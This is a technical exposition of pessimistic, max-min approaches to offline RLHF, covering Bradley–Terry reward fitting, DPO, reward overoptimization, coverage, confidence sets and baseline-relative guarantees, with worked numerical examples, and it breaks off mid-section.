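# Optimizing against the worst plausible reward in RLHF: max-min formulations and their tractable relaxations

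## Preference data, reward models and the danger of trusting the best fit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers usually first fit a *reward model*, a function that gives every response a score, to these judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The scores are only estimates, and some rest on a handful of judgements, but training moves the language model toward the highest-scoring response whether or not the score is right. One family of methods guards against this with a rule called pessimism, which judges a language model by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. In its strict form, the rule is a max-min problem in which the goal is to choose the language model with the highest value under its own worst plausible reward.

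A *prompt* $x$ is the text a user sends, and a *response* $y$ is the text the model returns. In reinforcement learning terms, we treat the model as a *policy* $\pi(y\mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The data are *pairwise preferences*, records $(x, y^+, y^-)$ of a judge preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$. The judge is often a person but can be another model.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version of the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a large preference dataset is noisy.

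In *offline* RLHF, developers work from a fixed dataset. In *online* RLHF, they keep collecting comparisons on responses from the current policy, so new data can correct mistaken scores. Offline data need not come from the model being trained. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, cite UltraFeedback as an example, a widely used dataset whose responses come from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4.

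### From comparisons to a reward

To turn preferences into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce preferences. The standard choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that the better response is preferred.

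The *likelihood loss* measures how badly a candidate reward $r$ fits the data. In the form that Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use, it is a sum over all recorded comparisons:

$$\ell(r) = -\sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

A lower value means a better fit, and *maximum likelihood* picks the reward $\hat r$ that minimizes $\ell$. An ordinary reward model approximates this "best fit". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the Bradley–Terry model is only a local approximation to a complex feedback process. Most of the theory of pessimism instead assumes the model is correct and deals with what goes wrong when the data are too few or in the wrong places.

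The formula depends only on differences between rewards. If we add a term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to any reward $r$, every preference probability stays the same, and so does $\ell$. Preferences therefore determine a reward only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, however much data we collect.

Researchers who need definite reward values choose the additive constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are linear in known features and requires the coefficients to sum to zero.

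### From a reward to a policy

Given a reward, the second step looks for a policy with a high score that stays near the model from before preference training, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity to maximize is the *KL-regularized value*

$$J(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

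The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily $J$ penalizes this divergence. Developers usually maximize $J$ with a reinforcement learning algorithm; *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) names PPO and GRPO, two policy-gradient methods.

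On paper the problem has an exact answer. Collecting terms gives

$$J(r,\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_r(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)\big], \qquad \pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second vanishes only when $\pi=\pi_r$. So the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. A per-prompt constant $c(x)$ cancels in the rescaling and leaves $\pi_r$ alone.

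However, as Cen and colleagues point out, the constant shifts the best attainable value of $J$ by the average of $c(x)$. This is harmless with a single reward, but pessimism compares values across many rewards. Subtracting any constant from a reward leaves its fit to the data unchanged, so the worst value is always minus infinity unless a convention fixes the constant.

Nobody can compute $Z_r(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. They solve the formula for the reward and put the result into the likelihood loss:

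$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_i \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

The term with $Z_r$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference. This leaves the *direct preference optimization* (DPO) loss, which trains the policy on the preference pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

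DPO is simpler to run, but with exact optimization over all policies it yields the same result, the optimal policy for the best-fit reward $\hat r$. Barla and colleagues criticize both methods for maximizing $\hat r$ as though it were a perfect estimate of the true reward. In this literature, a learner that does this is called *greedy*.

### Three responses and 104 comparisons

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Judges have compared A with B a hundred times and C with B four times, but they have never compared A with C.

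| Comparison | Wins | Best-fit reward gap | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| C against B | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The two gaps are separate unknowns, so maximum likelihood sets each to the log-odds of its own win rate, $\log(70/30)\approx 0.85$ and $\log(3/1)\approx 1.10$. The standard errors come from the curvature of $\ell$ at its minimum, which gives $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$ for $n$ comparisons and win rate $p$. With $n=4$ this is rough, but the order of magnitude is right. A and C were never compared directly, but each was compared with B, which puts all three on one scale. Zhu and colleagues state the general condition that the graph linking compared responses must be connected.

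A greedy learner picks C because its fitted reward is 0.25 higher than A's, but the standard error of that lead is about 1.18, nearly five times the lead. If the next judge preferred B to C, the estimate for C would fall from 1.10 to 0.41, well below A's. One more loss for A would only lower its estimate from 0.85 to 0.81. A response exactly as good as B would win at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time, but it would win at least 70 of 100 only about four times in 100,000. Barla and colleagues use a similar example with two responses, in which the riskier one has a tiny lead and greedy methods choose it.

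The problem gets worse with more responses, and language models have an enormous number of them. Suppose ten responses are all exactly as good as B, and judges compare each with B four times. The chance that at least one of them wins three or more is about 98%, and any that does will outscore A. A response that wins all four has no finite best fit unless the rewards are bounded. The greedy learner takes the maximum, so it selects for upward errors, and the largest errors occur where data are thinnest. As a result, the score under the reward model keeps climbing while the actual quality of the responses falls, which is usually called *overoptimization*.

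Online training partly corrects this mistake, because a learner that favours C collects more comparisons involving C and soon estimates C's reward more accurately. An offline learner collects no new comparisons, so the mistake remains.

### Coverage

How much a greedy learner risks depends on *coverage*, that is, how often the dataset contains the sort of response that a given policy would produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume that the reference policy generated the data and measure the coverage of a policy $\pi$ by an average density ratio:

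$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A value near 1 means that $\pi$ produces much the same responses as the data, and a large value means that $\pi$ relies on responses that are rare in the data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) uses the largest ratio instead of the average, but the two are equal for a policy that always gives the same response to a single prompt.

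The example's 104 comparisons contain 208 responses, of which 100 are A, 104 are B and 4 are C. If we use these shares in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy that always answers A has $C^\pi = 208/100 \approx 2.1$, and the policy that always answers C has $C^\pi = 208/4 = 52$.

Huang and colleagues use this number to separate two kinds of guarantee. Under *single-policy coverage*, the amount of data a learner needs to do about as well as some policy $\pi^*$ depends only on how well the data cover $\pi^*$. Pessimistic methods aim for this kind of guarantee. Greedy methods typically have guarantees that depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. Even if the learner only needs to match A and the data cover A well, the greedy guarantee is as weak as the evidence about C, because an error about C is enough to draw the learner away from A.

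The KL penalty helps somewhat, since it is larger for moves toward a rare response, but it doesn't account for how many comparisons support each estimate. With the same shares used as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, A starts out 25 times as probable as C, and C overtakes A only when $\beta$ falls below $0.25/\log 25 \approx 0.08$. If every count were 100 times as large, so that C had won 300 of 400, the estimates, shares and threshold would stay the same, but the standard error of C's lead over A would shrink from 1.18 to 0.12. Huang and colleagues use a more general argument and also conclude that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting to the reward model.

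Greedy training still works much of the time, and Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, offers an explanation. When the loss measures only whether the top-ranked response is the right one, the greedy offline learner's expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. The result requires that the reference policy generates the comparisons, the true reward lies in the model class, rewards are bounded, and the best response leads every alternative by a fixed margin.

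Much of practice doesn't meet those conditions, including datasets like UltraFeedback. The exponent also depends on coverage, because it is determined by how much the average loss rises when a reward model ranks the wrong response first. That average is over pairs from the reference policy, so rare responses have little effect on it. In the example, setting the gap between A and B to zero raises $\ell$ by 8.2, while doing the same for C and B raises it by 0.5. Kang's theorem is good reason to trust the best fit when data are plentiful and come from the right policy, but it gives little reason to trust it about C. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-response problem in which the greedy choice does badly at every sample size.

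To get protection, one first has to decide how much worse than $\hat r$ a reward can fit the data and still count as plausible. Because the constant $c(x)$ is arbitrary, one also has to choose a baseline policy and subtract its reward before taking the worst case. The max-min problem is then well defined, and for rewards that are linear in known features one can solve it almost as written. For neural reward models one has to relax it, for example by replacing the full set with a few trained reward models or a hard constraint with a penalty. Each relaxation changes the problem, so one then has to check whether single-policy coverage, the reason for being pessimistic, still holds for the algorithm that is run.

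## Defining the set of plausible rewards and the max-min problem

A reward counts as plausible if it fits the preference data nearly as well as the best fit $\hat r$ does. Let $\mathcal G$ be the class of rewards under consideration, such as every function that a given neural network can represent. The *confidence set*, or version space, is

$$\mathcal R_\zeta = \{\, r\in\mathcal G : \ell(r)\le \ell(\hat r)+\zeta \,\}.$$

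The margin $\zeta$ is in units of log-likelihood. With $\zeta=2$, the set contains every reward under which the observed judgements are at least $e^{-2} \approx 14\%$ as probable as under $\hat r$.

In the running example, judges preferred A to B in 70 of 100 comparisons and C to B in 3 of 4. With $\zeta=2$, A's reward can lie anywhere from 0.42 to 1.30 above B's, and C's anywhere from 1.00 below B's to 4.19 above. C has the higher best-fit reward, but the data don't rule out that it is much worse than B.

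### How large the margin has to be

Optimizing against the worst case over the set protects the learner only if the set contains the true reward $r^*$. So $\zeta$ has to be large enough that the set contains $r^*$ except with small probability $\delta$.

For a finite class of $M$ rewards, $\zeta=\log(M/\delta)$ is large enough to keep the true reward $r^*$ in the plausible set with probability at least $1-\delta$. To see why, fix any reward $r$ and divide the probability it gives to the observed judgements by the probability $r^*$ gives them. This ratio is $e^{\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)}$, and its expected value is 1 when $r^*$ generates the judgements. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$. Summing over all $M$ rewards, the probability that any of them, including $\hat r$, has a loss more than $\log(M/\delta)$ below that of $r^*$ is at most $\delta$. For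 1,000 rewards and $\delta=5\%$, $\zeta$ is about 9.9.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends this to infinite classes by replacing $M$ with a *bracketing number* $\mathcal N$, roughly the number of rewards in the class whose predicted preferences differ by more than $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The margin is $\zeta=c\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$ for an unspecified constant $c$. For rewards linear in $d$ features, $\log\mathcal N$ grows like $d\log N$.

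Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, show that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. For $d\ge 3$, the smallest margin that works for every set of comparisons and every true coefficient vector is of order $d\log(eN/d)+\log(1/\delta)$. If the feature vectors are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, $d+\log(1/\delta)$ is enough.

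With plenty of well-spread data, the excess loss $\ell(r^*)-\ell(\hat r)$ is approximately distributed as half a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, by Wilks' theorem. Under this approximation, the plausible set with $\zeta=2$ contains the true reward 95% of the time when there is one unknown gap, 86% when there are two, as in the example, and only 5% when there are ten. With ten gaps, 95% coverage requires $\zeta\approx 9.2$.

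For neural networks, a simple count gives a margin too large to be useful. A network with $p$ parameters of 16 bits each can represent up to $2^{16p}$ rewards, so $\log M$ can reach $16p\log 2$. The reward that scores every response equally has a loss of $N\log 2$, so the set would include this uninformative reward until there were more than 16 comparisons per parameter. The effective size of the class may be far smaller, but the formula doesn't specify which $\zeta$ a developer should use.

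### The shape of the set

Many methods use a simpler set than $\mathcal R_\zeta$. One option is an *ellipsoid* around $\hat r$, which comes from replacing $\ell$ with its quadratic approximation at the minimum. Zhu and colleagues use an ellipsoid for linear rewards, where it gives the worst case in closed form. For $\zeta=2$ the approximation is good for A and poor for C:

| Reward relative to B | Best fit | Likelihood set | Ellipsoid |
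|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.30 | 0.41 to 1.28 |
| C | 1.10 | −1.00 to 4.19 | −1.21 to 3.41 |

The likelihood set is lopsided because a few wins are weak evidence against a very large reward. Chardon and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of $\ell$. A comparison with a reward gap of $t$ adds at most $e^{-|t|}$ times the squared feature difference to the curvature, so comparisons with nearly certain outcomes barely constrain the quadratic approximation. If C had won all four comparisons, an ellipsoid would have no finite best fit to centre on, but the likelihood set would still exist and would contain every reward for C at least 0.43 above B's.

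Another option is to give each response its own reward interval. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) allows each reward to differ from its estimate by up to a radius $\kappa(x,y)$, which is larger for responses that judges have rarely compared. In the worst case, every reward is at the bottom of its interval, whatever the policy. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(\hat r-\kappa)/\beta}$, which is the ordinary DPO policy reweighted by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$.

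Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then picks the reward from the set. In the likelihood set and the ellipsoid, a single limit applies to the total misfit, so lowering A leaves less room to lower C. With separate intervals, the adversary can lower both to the bottom of their intervals. A policy that answers A 94% of the time and C 6% of the time has a worst-case reward of 0.44 over the likelihood set but 0.34 over the two intervals in the table. Always answering A gets 0.42 in both cases. A little hedging therefore improves the worst case over the likelihood set but worsens it over the intervals.

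The intervals can still be better when there are many responses. Suppose there are ten unknown gaps and we want 95% confidence in all of them at once. The likelihood set then needs $\zeta\approx 9.2$, and the adversary can apply all of it to A, which puts A 0.04 below B. Ten separate intervals need a margin of only about 3.9 each, which keeps A at least 0.25 above B.

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) proves a general version of this for linear rewards that the learner observes directly, with noise. Its generalization of separate intervals has an error bound never worse than the ellipsoid's, up to logarithmic factors. The result doesn't cover preference data, but the reason behind it also applies there. A joint set has to grow with the total number of unknowns, even if the comparator depends on only one of them.

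### The max-min problem and its guarantee

Given a set, the max-min problem is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R_\zeta} V(r,\pi), \qquad V(r,\pi)=J(r,\pi)-\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)],$$

where subtracting the reward of a fixed baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ removes the arbitrary constant. Write $\underline V(\pi)$ for the inner minimum, the worst-case value of $\pi$.

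The guarantee compares $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$, called the comparator. Adding and subtracting worst-case values gives

$$V(r^*,\pi^*)-V(r^*,\hat\pi) = \big[V(r^*,\pi^*)-\underline V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\underline V(\pi^*)-\underline V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\underline V(\hat\pi)-V(r^*,\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value of any policy. The last bracket is at most zero if $r^*$ is in the set, because a minimum over the set can't exceed the value at one of its members. Only the first bracket remains. The baseline term cancels on the left and the KL term cancels on the right, which leaves

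$$J(r^*,\pi^*)-J(r^*,\hat\pi)\ \le\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R_\zeta}\ \mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi^*,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\Big[\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is at most the width of the set at $\pi^*$, the difference between the highest and lowest values of $V(r,\pi^*)$ over rewards $r$ in the set. In the example, with B as the baseline, the learner does at most $1.30-0.42=0.88$ worse than the policy that always answers A. For the policy that always answers C, the bound is 5.2, which is too loose to be of much use.

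The proof assumes *realizability*, meaning that $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal G$. If $r^*$ is outside $\mathcal G$, no margin can put it in the set of plausible rewards, and the worst-case value may overstate the true value of $\hat\pi$. The guarantee is called single-policy because coverage matters only for the width at $\pi^*$, and the data need not cover $\hat\pi$. For a greedy learner, the same decomposition uses $\hat r$ in place of the worst case, and its last bracket is the amount by which $\hat r$ overestimates the value of the learner's own policy, which can be large.

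### What happens when the margin is wrong

With $\zeta=0$ the problem reduces to greedy learning, and the learner picks C. Once $\zeta$ exceeds about 0.04, A has a better worst case than C. At $\zeta=2$, with B as the baseline and no KL penalty, the exact solution is to answer A 94% of the time and C 6% of the time. If the best-fit reward is correct, the expected reward of this mixture is about 0.24 lower than that of always answering C.

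A margin of 2 can still be too small. If C had won all four comparisons, its worst case would be 0.43, just above A's 0.42, even though C's rests on four judgements and A's on a hundred. Among ten responses exactly as good as B, the chance that at least one wins all four comparisons is 48%. Raising $\zeta$ to 3 lowers the worst case of a response with four wins to −0.11, but A's only to 0.33.

Too large a margin makes the learner ignore good evidence. In the original example, setting all three rewards equal raises $\ell$ by 8.75, so once $\zeta$ reaches 8.75, no policy has a better worst case than always answering B, even though A won 70 times in 100.

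More data shrinks the set at a given margin. If every count were 100 times as large, the worst cases at $\zeta=2$ would be 0.80 for A and 0.87 for C, so C would have the better worst case.

### An algorithm for general reward classes

Zhan and colleagues turn this argument into an algorithm, FREEHAND, for any bounded, realizable reward class. It fits $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood, keeps every reward whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the maximum, and returns the policy that solves the max-min problem without a KL penalty. Solving that problem is computationally hard in general. The judges compare *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions, and the reward can depend on the whole sequence. A language model's response is a trajectory in which each action adds a token.

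To bound the width, Zhan and colleagues first show that every reward in the set predicts nearly the right preferences on average over the data. They then use this to show that, with high probability, the mean squared error in the reward gap between two compared trajectories is at most of order $\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/N$ for every reward in the set. Here $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities.

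The remaining step is to get from errors on the data to errors on the comparator. Their coverage coefficient is the largest possible ratio between the two:

$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi^*,\,\tau'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(\tau,\tau')\sim\text{data}}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}}\right\},$$

where $\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')$ is the true reward gap between the trajectories minus the gap under $r$. The class matters here. If $\mathcal G$ contains every possible function, $C_r$ can be as large as the square root of the largest density ratio between $\pi^*$ and the data, but a linear class can make it much smaller. If the comparator is the baseline itself, $C_r$ is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline whenever $r^*$ is in the set.

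Putting these together, the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the comparator with

$$N = \tilde O\left(\frac{C_r^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

comparisons, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about four times the data. The dependence on the reward range is much worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model $\kappa=e^{R}+2+e^{-R}$ for rewards between 0 and $R$, so $\kappa^2$ is about 26 when $R=1$ and about 22,600 when $R=5$. When one response is almost certain to win, its exact lead has little effect on the judgements.

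FREEHAND assumes the learner knows how actions change the state. This holds when a language model appends tokens, but not when a robot moves through a room. For unknown transitions, Zhan and colleagues build a second confidence set out of transition models that nearly maximize the likelihood of the observed state changes. The inner problem then minimizes over both the reward and the transitions. The error bound gains a term proportional to $H\,R\,C_P\sqrt{\log(H\mathcal N_P/\delta)/N}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and $C_P$ and $\mathcal N_P$ are the coverage coefficient and class size for transitions. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) had already studied the max-min problem in which only the transitions are uncertain.

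### Whole responses or single steps

In the worst case, these bounds require the data to cover whole trajectories. This is a stronger requirement than in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step and each state and action only needs to appear often enough. Zhan and colleagues show that the weaker condition can be insufficient when the learner sees only preferences. Their example is a task with two steps and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and data containing only the sequences $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(a_2,a_1)$. In one world, each $a_1$ earns 1 and each $a_2$ earns 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Both sequences total 1 in both worlds, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the worlds. The best sequence in each world earns 2, but any policy falls short of that by at least 1 in one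 of the worlds, even though the data include both actions at both steps.

This example works only because the two actions are correlated in the data. If the data-collection policy had picked each action independently, $(a_1,a_1)$ and $(a_2,a_2)$ would also have appeared, and comparing them would have resolved the ambiguity. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that step-level coverage is enough for preference data when rewards add up over steps and the data-collection policy chose actions based only on the current state. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a pessimistic algorithm that needs such coverage only for the comparator, under additional assumptions about the class of value functions.

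These results help little with language models. As Jia and colleagues point out, a language model's state is all the text so far, so covering the last state and action already means covering the whole response.

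## Choosing what the worst case is measured against

The max-min problem subtracts the baseline's reward before taking the worst case, so it maximizes the policy's smallest lead over the baseline among the rewards that are plausible given the data. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this *relative pessimism* in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. *Absolute pessimism* instead takes the worst case of the policy's own value.

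### Normalizing a reward means choosing a baseline

A learner that observes rewards directly can optimize either the absolute worst case or the worst case relative to a baseline. Preference data determines rewards only up to an additive constant, so the absolute worst case is minus infinity unless that constant is fixed. Zhan and colleagues subtract a baseline because their confidence set limits the error in reward differences but not in the reward of a single trajectory.

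One way to keep an absolute worst case finite is to require rewards to lie between 0 and some maximum $R$. The adversary then shifts each candidate reward down until its lowest-scoring response gets 0, so a policy's value becomes its margin over that response, which can differ between candidate rewards.

Another way is to fix a policy $\mu$ and require every reward to average zero under it. A policy's value then equals its lead over $\mu$, so absolute pessimism with this normalization is relative pessimism with $\mu$ as the baseline. The choice of normalization can therefore affect the answer. If every response has its own coefficient, an absolute worst case under the sum-to-zero convention of Zhu and colleagues uses a baseline that picks responses uniformly at random. Ouyang and colleagues' convention, under which human-written demonstrations score zero on average, would make the human writers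 the baseline.

### Why the learned policy is no worse than the baseline

Suppose that the true reward $r^*$ is in the confidence set and the baseline is one of the policies the learner can choose. Then

$$V(r^*,\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R_\zeta}V(r,\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R_\zeta}V(r,\pi_{\text{base}})\ =\ V(r^*,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

As in the single-policy guarantee, the first inequality holds because $r^*$ is in the set, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value of any available policy. The equality holds because the baseline's reward cancels, leaving $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under every reward in the set. Adding the baseline's true reward to both ends gives $J(r^*,\hat\pi)\ge J(r^*,\pi_{\text{base}})$.

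This compares KL-regularized values. The expected reward alone can fall below the baseline's by at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is zero if the baseline is the reference policy.

The proof doesn't depend on the size of the set or on data coverage. Any margin $\zeta$ large enough for the set to include $r^*$ works, and raising it further can reduce the learner's improvement but never puts the learner below the baseline. This is useful for neural reward models, where theory gives no usable value for $\zeta$, because a developer can err on the high side. Too low a value is still dangerous, since a set that excludes $r^*$ breaks the first inequality.

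The guarantee covers only the baseline in the formula. In the running example, the learner always answers B if the baseline is B and the margin is very large. Under the sum-to-zero convention, the same margin makes it choose among A, B and C at random, which is worse than always answering B if C is bad enough.

### Relative pessimism before RLHF

The idea comes from ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the data often come from logging a system's normal operation, because trying new decisions on patients or students could harm them. The policy already in use is therefore a natural baseline.

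Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, assume that the rewards are known but that the effects of actions are uncertain. Their set $\Xi$ contains every transition model $\xi$ whose probabilities lie within a known error of the estimate. With $\rho(\pi,\xi)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ under $\xi$, they solve

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \big[\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_{\text{base}},\xi)\big].$$

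The usual practice at the time was to accept a new policy only if its lowest plausible return exceeded the baseline's highest plausible return. That test evaluates the two policies under different models, so even the baseline can fail against itself. Minimizing the difference between their returns over the plausible models evaluates both policies under the same model, so uncertainty that affects them equally cancels.

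Petrik and colleagues give an example with two plausible models. The baseline earns 2 in one and 1 in the other. One alternative action earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 in both. Neither action improves on the baseline in both models, but choosing between them with a fair coin earns 2.5 and 1.5, a gain of 0.5 in each. The older test would reject this randomized policy because its lowest return, 1.5, is below the baseline's highest return, 2.

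Their problem is NP-hard in general. If the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly, its return is a constant, and the problem reduces to absolute pessimism, which they can solve in polynomial time. They also bound how far the solution can fall short of the best policy. The bound adds the model error in the states the best policy visits to the error in the states the baseline visits, so it is weaker when the model is inaccurate in the baseline's states.

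Cheng and colleagues made relative pessimism work with neural networks. Their method, Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC), uses the policy $\mu$ that collected the data as the baseline. The adversary is a *critic* $f(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. ATAC solves

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ L(\pi,f^{\pi}),\qquad f^{\pi}\in\arg\min_{f}\ \big[L(\pi,f)+\lambda\,E(\pi,f)\big],$$

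$$L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big],$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in state $s$. The term $L$ is the critic's estimate of the lead of $\pi$ over $\mu$, up to a constant factor. The term $E$ is the squared Bellman error, which measures how badly the critic fits the observed rewards and next states. A small $\lambda$ lets the critic fit badly, so it means strong pessimism.

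Cheng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\mu$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$ if the policy class contains $\mu$ and the critic class contains every policy's true value function. The true value function has zero Bellman error, so it incurs no penalty at any $\lambda$, and $L$ is zero for $\mu$ with every critic. At $\lambda=0$, the critic does not depend on the rewards, and the method imitates $\mu$. With $N$ data points, the possible shortfall relative to $\mu$ includes a term proportional to $\lambda/N$, so $\lambda$ must grow more slowly than $N$ for that term to vanish.

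Matching the best policy that the data cover takes more tuning. The bound for that goal requires $\lambda$ of order $N^{2/3}$, and the error then shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$.

The ATAC paper tests the method on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robot control on which a score of 100 is roughly expert performance. On a walking task with data of mixed quality, ATAC scored 92.5, against 73.9 for the best of five earlier methods and 14.8 for the policy that collected the data. The paper also compares ATAC with a version that uses absolute pessimism, tuning $\lambda$ separately for each. On the final policies' median scores, ATAC did better on 17 of 24 datasets, worse on five and the same on two. The largest difference was on a hopping task, where ATAC scored 111.9 and the absolute version 46.5, below the data-collecting policy's 64.7. In a sweep over $\lambda$ on one hopping dataset, ATAC beat the data-collecting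 policy for values from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only in a narrow range.

Neither ATAC nor any of the other methods beat the data-collecting policy on the eight datasets derived from human demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this policy was outside the class ATAC searches over, since people's actions can depend on earlier events and ATAC's policies depend only on the current state. Language models avoid this problem because they condition on all the text so far, but a small model may still be unable to reproduce responses that a much larger model wrote.

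*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) applies the same kind of game to preference data, again with the data-collecting policy as the baseline. Zhan and colleagues call their method's resemblance to ATAC superficial, because they subtract the baseline to deal with the missing constant, while ATAC does so to get the safety property. The reasons do differ, but the proof above relies only on the subtraction, so a method that subtracts the baseline for either reason gets both benefits.

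### How the baseline changes the answer

In the running example, A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons and C beat B in 3 of 4. Under the quadratic approximation with $\zeta=2$, a policy's worst-case lead over the baseline is its best-fit lead minus two standard errors. What follows omits the KL penalty.

With B as the baseline, the best policy answers A 95% of the time and C 5% of the time, almost the same mixture as over the likelihood set.

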